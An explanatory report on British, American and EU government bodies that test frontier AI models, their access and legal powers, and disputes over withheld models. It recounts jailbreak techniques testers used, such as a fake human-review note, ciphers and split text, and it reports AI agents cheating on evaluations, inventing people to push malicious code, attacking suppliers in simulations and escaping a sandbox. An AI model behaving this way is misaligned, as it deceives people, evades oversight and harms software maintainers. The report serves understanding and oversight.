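# Government AI evaluation bodies: legal backing, design and the risk of industry capture

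## What is a government AI evaluation body?

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests AI models and reports on their capabilities, their risks and the strength of their safeguards. It works mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, built by a few companies (developers). Britain founded the first such body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The United States set up a counterpart the same year, now best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission created its AI Office, whose duties include testing, in January 2024. Ministers or officials created all three by executive decision. The British and American bodies still have no legal right to see a model before its release, and depend on what developers agree to show them.

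### How evaluators test a model

The British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties, rather than a pass/fail test. The department added that the institute would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

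Much of the work measures capability, or what a model can do when someone wants it to. Testers give the model a task of known difficulty for people and see how far it gets. In spring 2026 AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Other capability tests are sets of questions. On one virology set in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), human experts scored 22%, while gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, scored about 41%, give or take eight points.

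These scores can be hard to interpret. A model that beats experts at answering questions about viruses may not be much help to a beginner in a laboratory. To find out, evaluators run uplift studies, which compare people working with the model against people working without it. Evaluators are still working out the methods, and NIST, the US standards agency, is taking public comment on draft practices for such studies until February 2027.

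A low score is even harder to interpret, because the testers may have failed to bring out the model's full abilities. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. An evaluation body can therefore be much more confident when it reports a danger than when it reports that there is none.

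Evaluators also attack a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers (smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs) and ban suspicious-looking accounts. Evaluators look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or disguising a request that gets past these safeguards, and above all for a universal jailbreak, which works on many requests. Attackers usually succeed if they try hard enough. The Singapore document cites a large competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI products.

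Government testers do this work in close contact with the company whose model they are testing. From May to August 2025, AISI probed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the exercise produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both companies had an interest in presenting the partnership well, but both accounts acknowledge that the testers found real vulnerabilities. AISI says the work is meant both to inform governments and to help developers secure their products.

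Evaluators also test how a model behaves when nobody supervises it. Researchers call such tendencies propensities, as distinct from capabilities, because a model that can deceive its user may never do so, or may do so when a task goes badly. Evaluators put the model in a realistic setting with tools, a goal and an opportunity to misbehave, then read the record of what it did. The British founding paper lists deceiving human operators, self-replicating and adapting to human attempts to intervene as the behaviours to look for. A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, and AISI studies this problem as a separate research topic.

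The founding paper also listed harms to society, such as biased output, psychological harm and effects on democracy. Some of these harms show up only after a model is released, in data on how people use it.

### What an evaluator needs to see

How much these tests can find depends on the access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. The table lists the kinds of model access and information the paper describes.

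| What the evaluator gets | What it allows | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The released product, through the public interface | Tests of what any customer could do | Guardrails hide the model's full ability, usage limits keep samples small, and the model is already in public use |
| Black-box access before release: the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers | Finding dangerous abilities and jailbreaks while the developer can still act | Testers can try only a sliver of all possible requests |
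| A "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse (a form of black-box access) | An estimate of the most the model could do in the wrong hands | Dangerous if misused |
| Grey-box access: the probabilities behind each word, some internal signals, further training on the evaluator's own data | More exact estimates, and a chance to bring out hidden behaviour | Exposes some of the company's design |
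| White-box access: all internal states of the model | Detection of behaviour that outside questioning misses entirely | The greatest risk of theft or reverse engineering |
| Internal documents: training data, the company's own test results, details of safeguards | Checks on the company's claims, and better-aimed tests | Leaks could help competitors or attackers |

Each kind of test depends on a different part of this list. A capability test needs the helpful-only version, because a model that refuses a task can look unable to do it. A safeguard test needs the protected product, and goes faster if the testers also know how the protections work. OpenAI acknowledged that AISI, which had this knowledge, found failures that would have been much harder for real attackers to find. Evaluators testing behaviour want the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because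 dangerous intentions sometimes appear there.

Time matters about as much as depth. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under European law, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team can run its existing tests in a week, but it has little time to design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons.

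Voluntary access can still be extensive. In 2025 Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with live classifier scores and its detailed content rules. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy guidance, and switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. The terms of such access are a weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually grant it to outsiders through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing and scope of the work and the publication of its results.

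### The three bodies

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that the British government announced in April 2023 and made permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and the government gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, in July 2026. It now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It employs more than 100 technical staff.

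CAISI belongs to NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration changed its name and emphasis in June 2025. Its web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a still newer name and describes the body as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial systems. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "superintelligence" in place of "AI". CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons.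 It also assesses foreign models, including China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which it can test without anyone's permission because they are free for anyone to download.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, exists mainly to implement and enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the Commission's department for digital policy. To do its job, the office develops methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, watches for unforeseen risks and investigates possible breaches of the rules. The decision also requires it to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, so it must promote the technology as well as supervise it.

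Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, among others, have similar institutes, which work with the British and American bodies through an international network on AI measurement and evaluation.

### Evaluators and regulators

An evaluator finds facts, while a regulator can order a company to act on them, for instance by fixing a fault, holding back a product or paying a fine. AISI's founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator". Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, made the same point about CAISI's work in May 2025. He said that people want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, "and we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

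An evaluator's findings can still reach someone with the power to act on them. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told a committee of the UK Parliament that AISI often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, so that Ofcom can apply its powers closer to the point where companies build their models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to give CAISI a legal basis, has described its evaluations as part of a toolbox for the regulators of individual industries. The EU AI Office can itself both run a test as part of an investigation and help prepare the Commission's decision on the result.

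### What a statute can give

A statute is a law passed by the legislature, and changing it takes another act. It can give an evaluation body its existence, a mandate, powers and money. A body can have some of these without the others, but talk of "putting the institute into law" tends to treat them as one.

A government AI evaluation body exists once it is an organisation with a name, staff and a place in government. The EU AI Office met this description from February 2024, when the decision creating it took effect, although the AI Act, the source of its powers, was still a proposal. The executive can abolish a body that exists only by executive decision, but not one established by statute.

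A body's mandate states what it is for. CAISI's is fairly detailed, but it rests on the Commerce Secretary's authority, so Lutnick could replace the earlier version in 2025 without an act of Congress. Obernolte's case for legislation starts from this problem. MeriTalk reports that he said at a January 2026 hearing that it is "unhealthy" for every new administration to start a brand-new agency, and that the work needs a long-term mission.

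Most people use "legal backing" to mean legal powers, of which there are several. A power of access obliges a developer to provide a model, perhaps before release. A power over information obliges it to hand over documents and answer questions. A right of publication lets the body report its findings without the company's agreement. A power to stop a release goes further and would make the evaluator a regulator as well. AISI has a mandate and a good budget but cannot compel access. In September 2026 Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A year earlier, the company had praised the benefits of deep access.

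The other three do not guarantee money, nor does funding require a statute. AISI has no statute but receives £66 million a year, under a government promise to fund it for the rest of the decade if it continued to need that amount. Governments can also pass laws without providing the means to enforce them. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, notes that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that the inspectorate of 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. In the United States, Congress authorises spending in one law and appropriates the money in another, so a law that made CAISI permanent would not by itself fund it. Obernolte has said CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

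Regulatory capture occurs when a public body or rule is steered away from the public interest and toward the interests of the industry it oversees. An evaluator that does not regulate can also be captured, because the companies it examines hold the models, the documents and much of the expertise it needs.

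## How well have these bodies worked without legal powers?

By February 2024, three months after its founding, AISI had begun testing models before their release, though it had no power to require access. Over the next two and a half years, developers shared more and more models with it. In September 2026, Anthropic launched a model that AISI had not seen, and the press reported that the US government had asked American companies to hold back new models until US officials had checked them.

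### What voluntary access produced

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. That November and December, they published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 they tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also examined an unreleased version of Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026.

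The best-documented findings concern safeguards. Anthropic has described several besides the universal jailbreak that led it to rebuild its defences. Government testers got past an early classifier with a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers and split forbidden text into harmless-looking pieces within a longer passage. They built a program that repeatedly adjusted a weak jailbreak until it became a universal one. Anthropic patched the first flaw and used the other attacks to improve its filters. Its staff were in touch with the testers daily at critical moments. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

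The Star reported that by May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Google's Gemini. Developers fixed particular gaps, but testers found more in later models. In its account, Anthropic mentions no launch that it postponed because of a government finding. Voluntary testing has clearly improved safeguards, but there is much less evidence that it has changed whether or when developers release models.

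AISI's work on cyberattacks has given the British government early warning. The institute estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

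Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with a select group of US companies that run critical technology, but never released it to the public. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI published its tests within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the government sent an open letter to business leaders, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK can learn from Anthropic's Mythos*. Legal powers probably wouldn't have made this much quicker.

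AISI did not need companies' cooperation for some of its results, because it was testing open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 it reported that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and CAISI together tested another open model, Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading American closed models. AISI also reported in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a problem for AISI because it relies on the scores.

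CAISI's access also grew. In early May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said that its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic now had updated terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. CAISI now had agreements with five leading American developers, none of which was legally required to sign.

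Developers also need to think the testers are worth their time. A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI has early access because developers respect it (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI recruited quickly, hiring 23 researchers in its first few months, as well as leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May 2024 its technical team had more than 30 people, less than a third of its present size. Its staff have come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

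### The dispute over Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. AISI had tested both before their release.

A week later, on 16 June, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the guardrails of both models before their launch. The member said that some of these could let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. The member asked the minister to accept that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" for models this capable, and to give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch.

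The minister did not say whether the claim was true. She replied that AISI had tested the models before launch, and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. Hansard also records her view that existing regulators were best placed to deal with the risks in their own sectors. She later said that AISI gives developers feedback and publishes its findings so that others can act on them.

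AISI's blog had no post on Fable 5's safeguards by late October 2026, although it carried an investigation of how Mythos 5 misbehaved in a separate test. Anthropic had given its own account four days before the debate, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The statement lists AISI among the testers who had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic wrote that none of them had yet found a universal jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. It added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one in time. Anthropic also wrote in the model's system card, the technical document published with a release, that outside evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions.

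Both accounts can be true, since the member of the Lords did not claim that AISI had found a universal jailbreak and Anthropic did not deny that narrow ones existed. They may also have meant different safeguards, because the member spoke of dangerous substances and Anthropic spoke of hacking. To settle the matter, AISI would have to publish how serious its findings were and whether Anthropic had fixed the problems by 9 June.

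Even if the claim is entirely correct, Anthropic broke no rule of the voluntary system. AISI takes no responsibility for release decisions, so a developer can learn of a flaw, decide it is acceptable and release the model. The member objected to that arrangement as much as to Anthropic's conduct.

The US government had already intervened far more forcefully. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had ruled out regulating models a year earlier, but on 12 June he sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

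The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

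CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the US government had cut off users' access to a product for more than two weeks even though its own evaluators thought highly of the safeguards. Export-control law let officials act, but the voluntary testing system did not require them to consult CAISI's results first. Anthropic complied but argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent statutory process.

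### Changes made without the legislature

Because both bodies rest on executive decisions, governments have been able to rename, move and redirect them without a vote in Parliament or Congress. The table lists the main changes.

| Date | Body | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AISI | "Security" replaces "Safety" in its name |
| June 2025 | CAISI | New name and new emphasis for the former US AI Safety Institute |
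| June 2026 | CAISI | A presidential order reorganises federal work on frontier models |
| July 2026 | AISI | Move from the science department to the Cabinet Office |
| September 2026 | CAISI | "Super Intelligence" enters its name |

AISI took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a note at the top of an older post by AISI (2024), but its work seems to have changed less than its name. It kept studying AI's effects on society, for instance in research from September 2025 on chatbots and voters and from June 2026 on whether AI systems admit to being AI. AISI later moved to the Cabinet Office, which had to answer for it two months after the move, when Anthropic withheld a model.

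President Trump signed the Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security on 2 June 2026. The order created a clearinghouse through which agencies share information on software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government while officials developed the approach behind the order, dealing with CAISI, the Treasury, national security agencies, and the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy.

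Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. CAISI would probably keep evaluating models internally and helping other agencies, but its ability to share findings with the public was in doubt. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. The officials were unnamed, but later events fit their accounts, because the White House offices took the lead in dealing with the companies.

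In late June those two offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of organisations allowed to use their most sensitive models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

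The White House also drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but chose not to publish it. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, will know the details. Outsiders so cannot tell what the reviewers test, what result would count against a model, or how much CAISI's findings matter. The process may not be fully voluntary either, since the same administration had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

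### The Mythos 5.1 episode

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. On 9 September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving similar American organisations access. AISI had not previously missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

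When it launched Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was coordinating with the US government to add more US and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". British officials were more worried in private, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models.

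Those fears looked better founded on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official's second reason was that the developers are American companies and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg.

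On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reported that AISI would not get access to these models either (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request, within three weeks of making it, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the president's representatives did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the change, so the American reason is unclear. The administration's general attitude was shifting at the time. On 9 October its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

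Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its pre-release access. He said Britain had worked closely with the US to secure this, and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, cited the Telegraph as saying that Narayan had lobbied for the change himself. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the British government was at the same time preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation.

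eWeek pointed out that AISI lost the period before launch when a developer can still change a model's safeguards. AISI could still study models already in use, and on 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The public had to rely largely on Anthropic for information about Mythos 5.1. The company reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. At least one outside partner also tested the model, and Anthropic disclosed that this partner saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

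Anthropic may have had its own motive for keeping AISI away. Weeks before the launch, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The incident was embarrassing for AISI too, because it had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

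Most of the evidence nevertheless points to Washington. The White House made the same request of OpenAI, Anthropic's announcement referred to coordination with the US government, and Narayan gave the assurance about access after the White House had changed its mind. The timing is the weak point in this explanation, because Politico reported the request more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. Anthropic may have acted on an earlier request or on its own guess about what officials wanted. The official's claim of a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's pre-launch tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, unless American testers had finished first. It is plausible that the policy became stricter after the export-control dispute. When that dispute ended, Anthropic promised to give "designated government partners" in the US expanded early access to its most capable models,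 and offered staff and computing power to help them test.

The episode is therefore weak evidence that companies punish an evaluator for unwelcome findings, although a company that wanted to do so could have withheld its model in the same way. It is much stronger evidence that a foreign government can interrupt an evaluator's work. The White House only had to ask the two companies, which had both seen in June what it could do to a developer and had no competing duty under British law. A British right of access would have made the request harder to grant, but it would not have stopped the US from using export controls again.

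Britain got its access back through diplomacy. Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

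## Why give an evaluation body legal backing, and why not?

Supporters of a British statute have been making their case since AISI's first year, and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 gave them their best example so far. Some want only a right to see models, or protection from ministers, while others want a regulator that can keep a model off the market. Several of the objections apply mainly to one of these proposals.

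### Guaranteed access

An evaluator can warn only about models it has examined, and its warnings are most useful before release, when the developer can still make changes. Without a law, developers decide which models it can examine. They may refuse access just when a model is most dangerous, so the law should require them to provide it.

*Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, made an early version of this argument. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it requested to their latest models. The institute also wanted evaluators to have the power to obtain training data and documents, because it is hard to anticipate a model's dangerous abilities without knowing what went into it. It warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which developers release a different version of a model from the one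 that was tested.

The voluntary system then improved. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI was already getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He defended the voluntary approach but did not rule out legislation. On 1 September, however, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first.

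Cooperation could also weaken for reasons unrelated to Washington. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that companies currently get a useful free service from AISI. As models become more dangerous, a company may prefer not to hear about a new risk, because the warning could later support a negligence claim against it. This prediction is plausible.

At least one large developer now supports mandatory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should require models that define the frontier to undergo government testing before release. In Parliament, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory access powers among ten gaps in Britain's framework.

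One can accept that goodwill is unreliable without making a statute the priority. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that AISI depend less on early access. It suggests that AISI help set requirements for British testing firms, develop its free testing software, Inspect, into an industry standard, and lead research on subjects such as tracing the actions of AI agents. These steps would be useful with or without a statute, but the government could not use them to find out what an unreleased model can do.

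### Independence from ministers and companies

A minister can redirect or close a body that exists only by executive decision. Evaluation needs staff, methods and relationships that take years to build, so the body should have a basis that outlasts any one minister. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended making AISI an independent statutory body for similar reasons. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. The government set up that centre in 2018 and intended to make it independent but never did, which the paper says made it less effective.

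AISI's own history offers more support for the voluntary model. AISI began under a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and has continued under Labour's Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. It has changed its name and department but kept its main work. Burnham's arrival brought a new AI minister and the prospect of regulation, according to the law firm TLT (2026). The argument for legal backing is stronger in the United States, where a new administration has already rewritten CAISI's mandate and an act of Congress is hard to pass or repeal. A British government with a solid majority can change a statute fairly easily, though it has to do so in public.

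An evaluator that needs a company's consent to see its next model has a reason to soften what it publishes about the current one. If the evaluator is also part of a government department, ministers may not want to publish findings that embarrass them or upset an ally. A statute could remove the first pressure by making access compulsory, and reduce the second by giving the evaluator its own right to publish. The Tony Blair Institute proposed giving such a body a mandate to share relevant information with regulators and the public while respecting trade secrets. It based the proposal on the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on health data and is legally independent of the health department.

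There is no documented case of a developer persuading AISI to suppress a finding, and AISI has published embarrassing results about Anthropic, OpenAI and its own test set-up. But outsiders would find it hard to detect a suppressed finding. A right of access alone would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because a body with full access could still need a minister's approval to publish.

### Consequences and accountability

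Testing protects the public only if somebody acts on the results. At present a developer can read a bad result and launch anyway, so the law should attach consequences to bad results. Ritchie compares AISI to an excellent fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI with medicines, whose makers help design the standards but cannot sell a drug until the regulator agrees. It concluded that testing means little without a statutory power to block a release. In July 2026 the institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reported in September that Parliament's Joint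 Committee on Human Rights also wants an oversight body "with teeth".

The first premise is overstated. Developers have repaired safeguards after government tests, and the British government has warned businesses based on AISI's results, even though the testers had no power to block anything. But the second premise is correct, because all of these responses were optional.

The democratic argument is that decisions about AI risk affect people who had no part in making them, so a statute should give those decisions to someone the public can remove. Sunak, who created AISI, told The Star that checking companies' homework is "the job of democratic institutions". Ritchie cites the launch of Mythos Preview, when American executives chose which organisations would get early help with their cyber defences and the British government had no formal say.

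Parliament already has some oversight of AISI. On 13 October 2026, MPs questioned AISI and government officials after hearing from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). A month earlier, the chair of another committee had asked Narayan in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). MPs can ask such questions without a statute, but the Lords debate on Fable 5 showed that they cannot count on full answers. A statute could require AISI to report regularly on which models it saw, what it found and which developers refused.

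Legislation can also receive too little democratic scrutiny. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, complains that ministers added far-reaching AI powers to a cyber security bill in October, at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had perhaps one day to examine them.

### Candour and unfinished science

Much of what AISI learns comes from informal help, such as developers gave with their safeguards, and a law can hardly compel that kind of help. A company under compulsion might route every answer through its lawyers and hand over only what the statute requires, so the government could end up with less information despite having a legal right to it. The Tony Blair Institute had a similar concern, arguing that AISI would lose its trusted position if it became a regulator.

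Ritchie takes this objection seriously, and answers that the evaluator and the regulator should be separate bodies with strict limits on what they share. AISI already withholds what companies tell it in confidence from Ofcom and the competition authority. A second answer is to hold a right of access in reserve, so that a developer that cooperates fully would never receive a formal demand and could go on talking to testers as before. Neither answer removes the risk entirely, since a company may become more guarded as soon as the power exists. But the objection is much weaker against a reserve power of access than against turning AISI into a regulator.

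Another worry is that Parliament would write today's test methods into law and find them obsolete within a year or two. The methods are immature. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes current practice as a "snapshot" of a rapidly advancing science. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants a strong statute, says a developer can game a test by training its model on the questions.

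Some proposals would be vulnerable to this. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would require a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, a measure of total computing work. A fixed threshold like that becomes outdated as developers find ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. A familiar remedy in British law is for the act to set out the duty and the purpose, and for an expert body to set and revise the thresholds, test methods and reporting formats. The Tony Blair Institute recommended this, and the EU did something similar when it left the 20 days for evaluations to a code of practice. The drawback is that whoever writes the detail gains a great deal of influence over how strict the law is.

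### Delayed and withheld releases

If one country requires AI models to pass a government test and almost no others do, developers may launch there late or not at all. Smith argues that Britain has no leading general-purpose developer of its own and needs foreign models both for its economy and to find weaknesses in its software before attackers do. A testing law that delayed these models could therefore leave the country less safe. Smith says regulatory friction is already delaying British access, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank.

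GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For Britain, the figure was 7%. The study's summary gives no minimum length for a delay, so these figures don't show how much time users lost.

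The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each of 68 cases. That total seems to count Britain and the EU separately, since 7% and 11% of 375 are about 26 and 41. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 cases. In nine, they named another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. These are informed judgements, not proof, and public sources may over-represent the reasons that companies like to give.

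Even if every judgement is right, the regulation involved was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Neither Britain nor the EU made government testing a condition of release in those years, so the study cannot show what such a condition would do. Smith cites the percentages without mentioning these limits.

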